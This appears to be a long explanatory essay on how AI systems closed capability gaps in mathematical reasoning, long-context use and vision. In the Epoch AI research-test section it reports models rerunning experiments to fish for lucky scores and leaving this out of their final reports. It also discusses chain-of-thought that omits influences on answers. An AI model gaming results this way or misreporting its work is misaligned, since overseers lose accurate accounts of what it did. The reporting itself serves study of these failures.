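If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and all have the correct format, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, each scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works best on problems the model already solves some of the time.

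Over 10,400 rounds, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working got longer, and it began to stop partway, write "wait", and go back over an earlier step. The new training included no examples of this. So a transformer could learn the missing mechanism for correcting errors, because later text can correct earlier text.

It is less clear how much of the ability was new. Yang Yue's team at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that, given enough tries per problem, models without this training solved at least as many problems as the same models with it. This suggests that the training mostly made rare successes common, at least in the fairly small models the team tested. That is still a very large improvement for someone who needs the right answer on the first try.

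| Date | Model | What had changed | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2 | Extra maths exercises | 6.9% |
| June 2022 | Google's Minerva | Size, maths papers, written working, majority vote | 50.3% |
| September 2024 | o1 | Reinforcement learning on working | 94.8% |
| December 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ordinary language model, better data and training | 86.5% |

The last row, from *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024), shows that reasoning training doesn't account for all the progress on MATH. The training made more difference on harder problems. On the 197 hardest problems in the paper's own collection, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 9.6% and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 41.1%.

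Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that bigger versions of the 2021 models wouldn't be enough, since every large gain came with new data or a new method. But that didn't mean a long wait. Minerva passed 50% after 15 months, far sooner than forecasters had expected, with 540 billion parameters instead of the projected 10^35.

### Altered and longer problems

Critics replied that good scores on familiar problems hid an inability to reason in general. Dziri, Lu and colleagues made the most explicit case that the problem was fundamental in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it became nearly perfect on the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on step-by-step solutions didn't help with the larger sizes, and neither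 did $90,000 of extra training. Results were similar on logic puzzles and on a problem of choosing numbers from a list.

They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data. This explains why wrong products often had the right last digit. The last digit of 437 × 826 depends only on 7 × 6, so a model can get it without doing the rest of the multiplication. They argued that writing one token after another was itself a "fundamental challenge" that step-by-step instructions could not fix.

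Later models did much better but still had limits. In 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng found that GPT-4o struggled to multiply numbers beyond four digits by four, while o1 managed up to about nine by nine. Its successor o3-mini reached about thirteen by thirteen. A person with pencil and paper would also make mistakes at that length, but wouldn't need to have practised each size if they knew the method. The models' range keeps growing, as one would expect from Marcus's 1997 experiment with binary numbers if training covers more and more cases.

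PlanBench, a benchmark that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether a model can plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks using a list of legal moves. A program checks every plan. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems, and almost none when the researchers replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones, a change that makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. Reasoning training greatly improved these results. When the same group tested o1-preview in September 2024, it solved 97.8% of the problems in their original wording and 52.8% of the reworded ones, but only 24% of the problems in the original wording that needed at least 20 moves.

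A team at Apple led by Iman Mirzadeh altered GSM8K instead. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), they turned 100 of its problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did a little worse on these. Some of that could be luck, since a model that is right 90% of the time will vary by about three points either way on 100 questions. Adding irrelevant details lowered scores more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted the five. With such details, GPT-4o's score fell from about 95% to 63% and o1-preview's to 77%, drops too large to be chance.

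Apple researchers published the best-known objection, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in June 2025. They tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The models could handle a few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number grew. As they approached that point, they also wrote out less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

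Compounding errors account for some of this, as Zhou and colleagues argued. A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, so even a model that gets 99.9% of moves right will finish without a mistake only 36% of the time. Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models were marked as failing had no solution. He also found that models could write a short program that printed all the moves for 15 discs. But neither point explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet went wrong within five moves on a solvable river crossing that takes 11. The Apple team suspected that the model had seen few river-crossing puzzles in training, which seems likely.

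In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck blames the Apple results on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says models from GPT-5.5 on are free of it. He gives no scores. A November 2025 experiment at the company Cognizant is better evidence that models can complete long sequences in principle. The researchers used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They had separate copies of the model vote on each move. Because they supplied the strategy, the experiment tested accuracy and not planning, but it shows that voting can keep errors from compounding over a very long sequence.

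### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Competition problems are new each year, which rules out leaked answers. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year later, AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had earned perfect scores. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned perfect scores, according to NDTV.

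Progress in research mathematics followed within months. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model worked out the solution itself, without a proof checker. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on November 20.

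On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. Unlike the unit distance proof, this was a joint achievement. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

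The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent groups confirmed it within a day. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of an error and nobody checked, the chance that all 17 million were right would be about one in 24 million. Lean removes that problem by rejecting any step that doesn't follow, but it doesn't make the proof understandable. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

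The gap that researchers described in 2021 has closed. Models passed the original benchmarks in 2024 and solved unfamiliar Olympiad problems in 2025, and mathematicians were using them for research by 2026. The best models still miss the occasional easy question, but that is a reliability problem. Closing the gap took about five years and a new way of training, but models kept the transformer design.

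### Whether the working produces the answer

Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models work but doubts that they reason the way their text suggests. He told Quanta Magazine that they do something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the written steps are like muttering to jog one's memory. In 2025 his group found that they could replace correct steps with irrelevant ones without hurting performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in leading open models had minimal effect on the answer.

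Models also leave out things that influenced their answers. Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the model used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

The rates are much lower on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often a model that gets a question in two logically equivalent forms, such as whether one place is south of another, changes its argument to justify inconsistent answers. This happened 2.17% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's, which cover only answers influenced by a planted hint.

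None of this reopens the gap, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it was produced. Even if half the steps can be removed, the other half may still help produce the answer, as the controls with dots and with working placed after the answer suggest. Doubt about the steps matters more where nobody can check the answer. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that people want right answers for the right reasons so that they can trust a system, and not only in fields like mathematics and code. The doubt also matters to anyone who hopes to catch a misbehaving model by reading its working.

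### Epoch AI's research test

Some long tasks give a model few easy ways to check its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new training technique. The target was SDPO, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen SDPO, each got 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

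On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, or 15% after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Its ideas seem to have come from older work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report barely mentioned the reruns, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out.

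The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still didn't match its results. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as having one. This is a single task, and they say progress has been exceptionally fast, so the failure is weak evidence of a lasting limit. But it fits the rest of the record. A model can test a step in mathematics with almost no compute, while each test here was a training run with a noisy result, and the models learned to exploit the noise.

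## Long context: capacity solved, dependable use only in part

GPT-3 could handle at most 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,500 words, including its reply. Anyone with questions about a novel had to split it into dozens of pieces. In April 2020 Iz Beltagy, Matthew Peters and Arman Cohan of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that transformers were "unable to process long sequences", because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence's length. They wanted to change attention and keep the rest of the transformer, so theirs was a mild version of the claim that closing a gap requires a new kind of system.

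### Why a million tokens looked out of reach

A million tokens is about 488 times GPT-3's window, so attention has to make 488², or about 238,000, times as many comparisons.

That number overstates the problem, because comparisons were a small part of GPT-3's computation. Passing one token through 175 billion weights takes about 350 billion operations. With full attention in all 96 layers, comparisons add about 5 billion per token at 2,048 tokens and about 2,400 billion at a million. Reading a million tokens would therefore take about 3,700 times as much computation as reading 2,048. In 2020 that was still far too expensive to sell, but faster chips and better software could plausibly eliminate much of the excess cost.

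Memory was the other obstacle. For every token it has read, a model stores a key, which later tokens are compared with, and a value, which holds the information they pick up. Without this key-value cache, the model would have to recompute both for the whole text each time it wrote a token. For GPT-3 with full attention, each token needs

2 (key and value) × 96 layers × 12,288 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 million bytes.

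The cache takes 9.7 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens and 4.7 terabytes for a million. A single conversation would fill 59 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. (GPT-3 in fact limited half its layers to nearby tokens, which reduces these figures by up to half.)

### How developers got there

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, reduced the memory that attention needs while it runs. Earlier programs wrote all the comparison scores to the processor's main memory as one table and then read them back. At a million tokens that table has a trillion entries for each attention head. But a token's output is only a weighted average,

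output = Σ e^(*s*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ / Σ e^(*s*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is its score with token *i* and *v*ᵢ is that token's value. A program can add up both sums one block of tokens at a time in a small, fast memory, and throw the scores away as it goes. The result is exact, and the memory needed grows with the length instead of its square. The number of comparisons stays the same, and training has to recompute the discarded scores.

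Models also needed a way to represent positions beyond those in their training. GPT-3 had learned a separate code for each of its 2,048 positions, so it had none for the 2,049th. Rotary encoding, from 2021, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score from comparing them reflects the distance between the two tokens. Models still failed at distances that were not in their training. In 2023 Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta squeezed the positions to fit the trained range, so that position 8,000 was treated as 2,000, for example. With at most 1,000 steps of extra training, this stretched Llama models from 2,048 tokens to 32,768. Squeezing makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, which slightly hurts performance on short texts.

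A third change let attention heads share keys and values, which shrank the cache without reducing the number of comparisons. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers but only 8 sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers in each key or value. It therefore stores about 328 kilobytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million tokens, where 64 separate sets would take 2.6 terabytes. Heads that share keys can differ less in which tokens they attend to, though the loss in quality is usually small.

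Sparse attention does reduce it, by letting each token attend to only some of the others. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says Google's open Gemma 4 models have five local layers, which attend only to nearby text, for every global layer, which attends to all of it. The primer *Gemma 4* lists 30 layers, a local window of 1,024 tokens and a context window of 256K for one version. If every layer stored the same amount per token, that version's cache at the full 256K would be about 17% of the size that full attention needs. But the local layers get information about distant text only through the global layers.

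Linear attention goes further and compresses everything read so far into a store of fixed size. This stops memory use from growing, but the model has to discard details before it receives the user's question. Developers often compromise by mixing linear and full attention. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, for example, uses three linear layers for each full-attention layer.

The last ingredient was training on long documents. Meta took Llama 3.1 from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens of text. Results from Yen, Mani and colleagues' *LEAPS* (2026) suggest that other factors matter more than the amount of such training. At 128K tokens, Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter base model scored 54.0% on recall tests. ProLong, a similar model of the same size, scored 95.1% with about 40 billion tokens of long-context training. Its developers credit their mix of texts and longer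 training sequences. But *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that performance levelled off or fell once the training window was roughly 10 to 100 times as long as the texts in the test.

The November 2026 figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

| Date | Model | Window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192, or 32,768 in a dearer version |
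| May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 |

Context windows grew nearly 500-fold in under four years, and then the leading models stayed at about a million tokens. Llama 4 Scout is a mostly nominal exception, since Meta trained it on texts of up to 256K tokens and relied on it to generalise to longer ones. Cost is probably one reason for the plateau. TrustList reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's input price doubles for requests above 272,000 tokens, so a 900,000-token prompt costs $14.40 for input alone.

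### Finding a fact in a long text

The size of a model's context window is the amount of text it accepts, which may be much more than it can use. In November 2023 the programmer Greg Kamradt devised the needle-in-a-haystack test to check this. He inserted a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco into a long string of Paul Graham's essays, then asked the model about it, varying the length of the text and the position of the sentence. GPT-4 Turbo, with a 128,000-token window, began to miss the sentence beyond about 73,000 tokens. Claude 2.1 also did badly, but Anthropic raised its score on a similar test from 27% to 98% by starting the model's answer with a phrase about finding the most relevant sentence. The information had been available to the model even when it failed the test. Within months, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle more than 99% of the time at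 a million tokens.

Models did worse on harder tests. In "Lost in the Middle" (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 75.8% of the time when that document came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it was in the middle. With no documents, it was right 56.1% of the time, slightly more often than when the answer was in the middle.

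RULER, which Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues at NVIDIA released in 2024, added tasks such as finding several needles, following a chain of variables and picking out the most common words. They counted a length as usable if a model scored above 85.6%, the score of an older, smaller model at 4,000 tokens. Only about half of the models that claimed at least 32,000 tokens passed at that length. GPT-4 fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced RULER's counting tasks because leading models scored nearly perfectly on them.

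In most of these tests the question and the needle share words, which makes the needle easier to find. NoLiMa (2025) removes most of that overlap. A model might have to work out which character has been to Helsinki from a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost over half their short-text score.

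NoLiMa tests knowledge as well as search, since the model has to know where the museum is. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length by keeping the question and needle fixed and adding only irrelevant text. All 18 models they tested became less reliable as the input grew, and the decline was faster when the needle's wording was less like the question's. Accuracy also fell when they added a near miss, such as a sentence about a college professor's writing advice when the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate. Strangely, models did better when the surrounding sentences were shuffled so that the text no longer made sense. Unlike Liu's team, the researchers found no notable effect of the needle's position, so that weakness may have faded by 2025. They work at Chroma, which sells software for finding relevant text and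 so benefits if long prompts work badly. But they published their code, and other groups had found similar declines.

Hong and colleagues did not identify the cause. One plausible explanation, which The Decoder attributes to Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind, is that a model has to divide its attention over the whole input. Under the attention formula, if the relevant token scored 10 points above every other token in an input of *n* tokens, its share of the attention would be e^10 / (e^10 + *n* − 1), which is 91% for 2,048 tokens but only 2% for a million. To keep 91% at a million tokens, its lead would have to grow by about 6 points. Training can produce bigger leads, but a longer text also contains more passages that resemble the right one and score nearly as well.

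MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests that difficulty directly. A long conversation contains several almost identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. The table shows scores on OpenAI's second version of the test, with eight such requests in each conversation. The first three rows come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), the next two from the software company CodingFleet, and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

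| Model | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 24.5% (at 1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 76% (at 1M) |
| GPT-5.4 | | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

OpenAI's best score in the longest range rose from 36.6% in March 2026 to 96.3% in September, but Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than the version before it.

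### Using the whole text

Some questions depend on the entire input. In GraphWalks, for example, a model gets a network as a long list of links and has to name every point reachable in a given number of steps. According to the blog Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256K tokens and 79.4 at a million. Part of that drop may come from the problem getting harder, because a longer list describes a bigger network.

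Huang and colleagues tested several abilities in 26 models at lengths from 8K to a million tokens, and averaged each model's scores over all lengths up to a limit. When they raised the limit from 128K to a million, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on MRCR, a retrieval test, fell from 85.0 to 49.7, but its score for learning to label text from examples was still 98.3. This makes sense because a model that overlooks a tenth of its examples can still learn the task from the rest, but a model that overlooks the one passage it has to retrieve will get the answer wrong.

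LEAPS, from October 2026, has the most discouraging results. Yen and colleagues distinguish recall from state tracking, in which a model must work out the result of a long series of changes. In one task, balls lie under five cups on each of 100 tables, the prompt lists thousands of swaps, and the model must report where the balls on one table end up. Leading models had nearly perfect recall at 512K tokens. On the cup task and similar ones with coins and market orders, they often did no better than a crude guess.

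The same models handled short versions well. Averaged over the state-tracking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.07 standard deviations above the mean of all models and lengths at 8K tokens, and 1.28 above it at 128K. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 2.04 to 0.52. Training on long documents doesn't seem to be enough to fix this. ProLong clearly beat Llama at recall, but neither did better than a crude guess at state tracking with 128K tokens.

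The researchers limited how much reasoning the models could write and told them not to use code, though a short program would solve the cups task immediately. The limit on reasoning doesn't fully excuse the failures. If each swap takes about 15 tokens, a 512K prompt contains some 34,000 swaps, but only about 340 of them involve the relevant table. A careful person would skip the rest and follow those with pencil and paper. The models that wrote out their reasoning often went through every swap until they ran out of space. A model probably can't follow that many swaps in a single pass, so it has to write some down, and choosing which ones is part of the skill. LEAPS doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or later models, which may do considerably better.

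Ordinary questions about documents also get harder with length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at 32K and 128K tokens, and the median accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points. Most models also invented more answers about things that weren't in the documents. For Llama 3.3 70B, that rate rose from 42% to 54%. One model showed no decline, so the problem isn't inevitable at these lengths.

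### Search, summaries and notes

Developers can often avoid long prompts by using a retrieval system, which splits documents into passages and puts only those most similar to the question in the prompt. Hong and colleagues tested the best case for this approach by asking models questions about a chat history, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did significantly better with the short version, and a gap remained when they could reason before answering. A real retrieval system would help less, since it sometimes picks the wrong passages.

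The approach also scales to much longer text. *MSA* (2026) builds a similar selection step into the model's attention. As the stored text grew from 16,000 tokens to 100 million, another model's rating of its answers fell by only 8.8%. But the test used questions that a few passages can answer. Retrieval helps much less with finding two contradictory contracts among a thousand, because there are 499,500 pairs and nobody knows in advance which words to search for.

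A model can work on a task too long for its context window by writing a summary when the window fills up and continuing from that. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed, and that repeated summarising makes the loss worse. For GPT-6 Astra, it therefore introduced notes that carry over between windows, and kept earlier windows searchable. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 can stay focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes.

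Notes suit state tracking especially well. A model that reads the swaps in batches and writes down each ball's position after every batch never needs to reread the earlier text. Notes work less well when the model can't tell what will matter later. A lawyer's note on a contract may leave out a clause that becomes important when another contract turns up. The lawyer can reread the contract, and so can a model with searchable files, if something prompts it to look. Whether stored text can also replace learning on the job is a separate question.

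### Separate verdicts on length, retrieval and reasoning

The length gap closed in February 2024, less than four years after GPT-3. Developers changed how attention stores and selects information, but most of the resulting models are still transformers. Beltagy and his colleagues were right that attention needed improvement, although FlashAttention showed that exact attention could handle much longer inputs than they expected.

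The retrieval gap has partly closed. By 2024, models could find a single planted sentence in a million tokens of text, and by September 2026 they could pick the right one from eight near-identical passages. They are less dependable at answering everyday questions about documents, especially when the answer is worded differently from the question or isn't there at all.

Reasoning over the whole text is still unsolved for models working from the prompt alone, since the best models on LEAPS lose track of changes that they follow easily in short texts. Code or notes partly close the gap, at least where a short record of the current state is enough. People need such aids too. Reading a million tokens takes a person about 50 hours, and on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents, human experts with 15 minutes per question got only 53.7% right. The fair comparison is with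 a person who has plenty of time and a notepad, who could still follow the cups.

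## Combining sight and language: broad success with failures in simple seeing

Until about 2021 most language models learned from text alone. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no such model could learn what words mean, and illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the people. It manages small talk well. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

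Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, so a model that gets only words has nothing to learn the relation from. Like LeCun's claim about the table, this is a claim that a kind of training can't teach something. It is hard to test, because a model could give good advice about bears and still lack meaning in this sense. They accepted that a model might learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as images, so their argument doesn't cover models trained on both.

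Text seems to teach more about the visible world than the story suggests. In 2022 Jack Merullo and colleagues connected an image network to a language model trained only on text. They left both unchanged and trained only a linear map from the image network's outputs to the language model's inputs. The language model could then caption images. Bender and Koller could reply that the captioned images used to train the map provided the grounding. But a linear map can do little more than stretch and rotate, so the two networks must already have organised some of their concepts in similar ways.

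In 2020, vision and language were also mostly handled by separate systems. A typical program for answering questions about photographs picked from a fixed list of a few thousand common answers, and developers had to retrain it for each new task.

### How developers joined the two

OpenAI's CLIP, from January 2021, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web, in batches of 32,768. For each image, CLIP had to pick out the right caption from all those in the batch. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, the probability it gives to the right caption is

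*p* = e^(*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*),

where *τ* sets how much small differences count. Training raises *p*, and also raises the matching probability for picking an image given its caption.

CLIP can then sort images into categories that nobody trained it on. If a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 with "a photo of a cat", CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 99.3% when *τ* = 0.01. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) applies the same method to classroom images, comparing each image with a description of each engagement level. But CLIP can only choose among descriptions that someone supplies.

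DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) could write its own answers. Its developers kept a trained image network and a 70-billion-parameter language model fixed, and trained new layers that let the language model attend to the image. With 32 examples in the prompt, it beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks. LLaVA (2023) used a simpler method that many later models copied. It converts image features into the format of word tokens and puts them in the prompt.

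The third approach is to train one model on text and images together. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes joint training on about 15 trillion mixed tokens and reports that this improves both language and vision, whereas adding vision to a finished language model tends to compromise one of them. However, Kimi K2.5 itself started from an existing language model, Kimi K2. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes a Google model with no separate image network.

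To see how a picture becomes an answer, suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 a drawing of two circles and asks whether they touch.

1. Software resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 24 × 24 = 576 square patches. Each patch is 14 pixels wide and has three colour values per pixel, or 588 numbers.
2. CLIP's image network turns each patch into 1,024 numbers, using attention to add information from the rest of the picture.
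3. A small network converts these into 4,096 numbers, the same format the language model uses for a word. The picture is now 576 tokens.
4. The language model processes these tokens along with the question. Attention lets the word "touch" draw on the patches where the circles come closest.
5. The model predicts the next token, such as "No".

A five-pixel gap between the circles is about a third of a patch wide. Answering correctly then depends on whether steps 2 and 3 preserve a detail inside one or two of the 576 patches.

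### Expert-level questions

MMMU, a benchmark from November 2023, has 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, with pictures such as charts, medical scans and sheet music. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with vision, got 56%. College seniors with textbooks got between 76.2% and 88.6%. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had passed that range by January 2026, with 92.8%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8%, just above the best human score.

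Some of this success required no sight. A model Google released in 2023 got 42.9% on MMMU without the images. If guesses are right a quarter of the time, the model could answer only about a quarter of the questions from the text alone. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) therefore overstates the problem when it takes this score to mean that 42.9% of the questions don't need their images. MMMU-Pro, a harder version, leaves out questions that text-only models could answer and offers up to ten options. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.6% on it with tools, near the top of the range that the designers estimated for people.

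Results on newer tasks are mixed. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model sees about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan. Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of 0.586, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. It also came first on the scientific images in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), but answered only 103 of the 161 questions correctly on all three attempts.

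### Simple things that models misread

Other researchers wrote questions that take almost no knowledge to answer. The table gives the best score when each test appeared, and a later score where one is available. The first BLINK score comes from Fu and Hu, the BlindTest score from Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, and the BabyVision score from Chen and colleagues.

| Test | People | First score | Later score |
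|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground (2022) | 85.5% | 14.5% | 58.75% (GPT-4V, 2023) |
| BLINK (2024) | 95.7% | 51.3% | About 60% (GPT-4o, 2024) |
| BlindTest (2024) | 100%, assumed | 77.8% | |
| ZeroBench (2025) | | 0% | About 10% (early 2026) |
| ClockBench (2025) | 89.1% | 13.3% | 50.1% (early 2026) |
| BabyVision (2026) | 94.1% | 49.7% | |

Winoground has 400 pairs of images whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". To pass, a model must match each caption to its image and each image to its caption, which random guessing does one time in six. Early models did worse. A model that ignores word order gives both captions the same score, and a tie counts as a failure.

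CLIP's training helps explain why it struggled with word order. A batch of random captions rarely contains two with the same words in a different order, so CLIP could nearly always pick the right caption without using word order. In 2023 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues added captions with swapped words to the training, and CLIP got much better at distinguishing them from the correct ones. So the weakness came at least partly from the training task, which developers could change without replacing the network.

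The BLINK benchmark has 14 tasks that people can do almost instantly, such as judging which of two marked points is closer to the camera. GPT-4V beat random guessing by only 13 percentage points. The BLINK paper found that specialised vision programs did much better, so the pictures contained enough information for a higher score.

BlindTest is simpler still, with seven tasks that include counting how many times two lines cross, identifying the circled letter in a word, and counting overlapping rings like those in the Olympic logo. GPT-4o counted the crossings correctly 42% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 20.25% on pictures of five to nine rings, about what it would get by always answering five. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues left much more space between the shapes, most models improved and some were almost perfect. The models had evidently understood the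 questions and failed because the shapes were too close together.

In ClockBench, models read the time from 180 analogue clocks. When they misread a clock, people were typically off by about three minutes and the best model by about an hour. The later score in the table comes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. ZeroBench is weaker evidence of a gap, because it includes only questions that the models of the day got wrong, so their scores had to start at 0%. Many of its questions are also hard for people.

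BabyVision compares models with children and adults. It has 388 questions of 22 kinds, such as tracing a line through a tangle, finding a shape's shadow and counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden. On the block-counting questions, the best model got 20.5% and adults got 100%. Eighty children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 tried a shorter version. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. The comparison with children is rough because they all went to one school and the shorter version has only 20 questions, so 20 points is a difference of four questions. The comparison with adults is more reliable because 16 people answered every question.

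### Why models miss what is in the picture

One explanation is that models answer from what is usually true and barely use the image. An Vo and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing models familiar things with one detail changed, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. When asked to count, the models averaged about 17% accuracy. But this tendency can't explain all the failures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that models now do very well on several early tests designed to stop them from answering without looking. Models also can't rely on familiar patterns when the image is a tangle of random lines.

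A second explanation is that the image network loses fine detail before the language model gets it. In most of these models, the image network processes the picture without access to the question, so it can't select the details the question depends on, such as a five-pixel gap. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues checked whether the detail was lost by using linear probes, very simple classifiers trained to read an answer directly from the image features. In two small open models, the probes got at least 99.47% right on two of the tasks, so the detail had survived and the language model was failing to use it.

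*Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry* suggests the opposite. On its tasks, which include finding text hidden in a picture, fine-tuning the image network brought rapid improvement, but examples in the prompt and extra training of the language model didn't help. The two results are compatible if different tasks fail at different stages. Information about the gap between circles may reach the language model in a form it hasn't learned to read, while the image network may not pass on hidden text in a usable form. Models with no separate image network, such as Gemma 4 12B, offer a further test. If processing the picture before the question causes the trouble, they should do better on BlindTest than other models of similar size and training.

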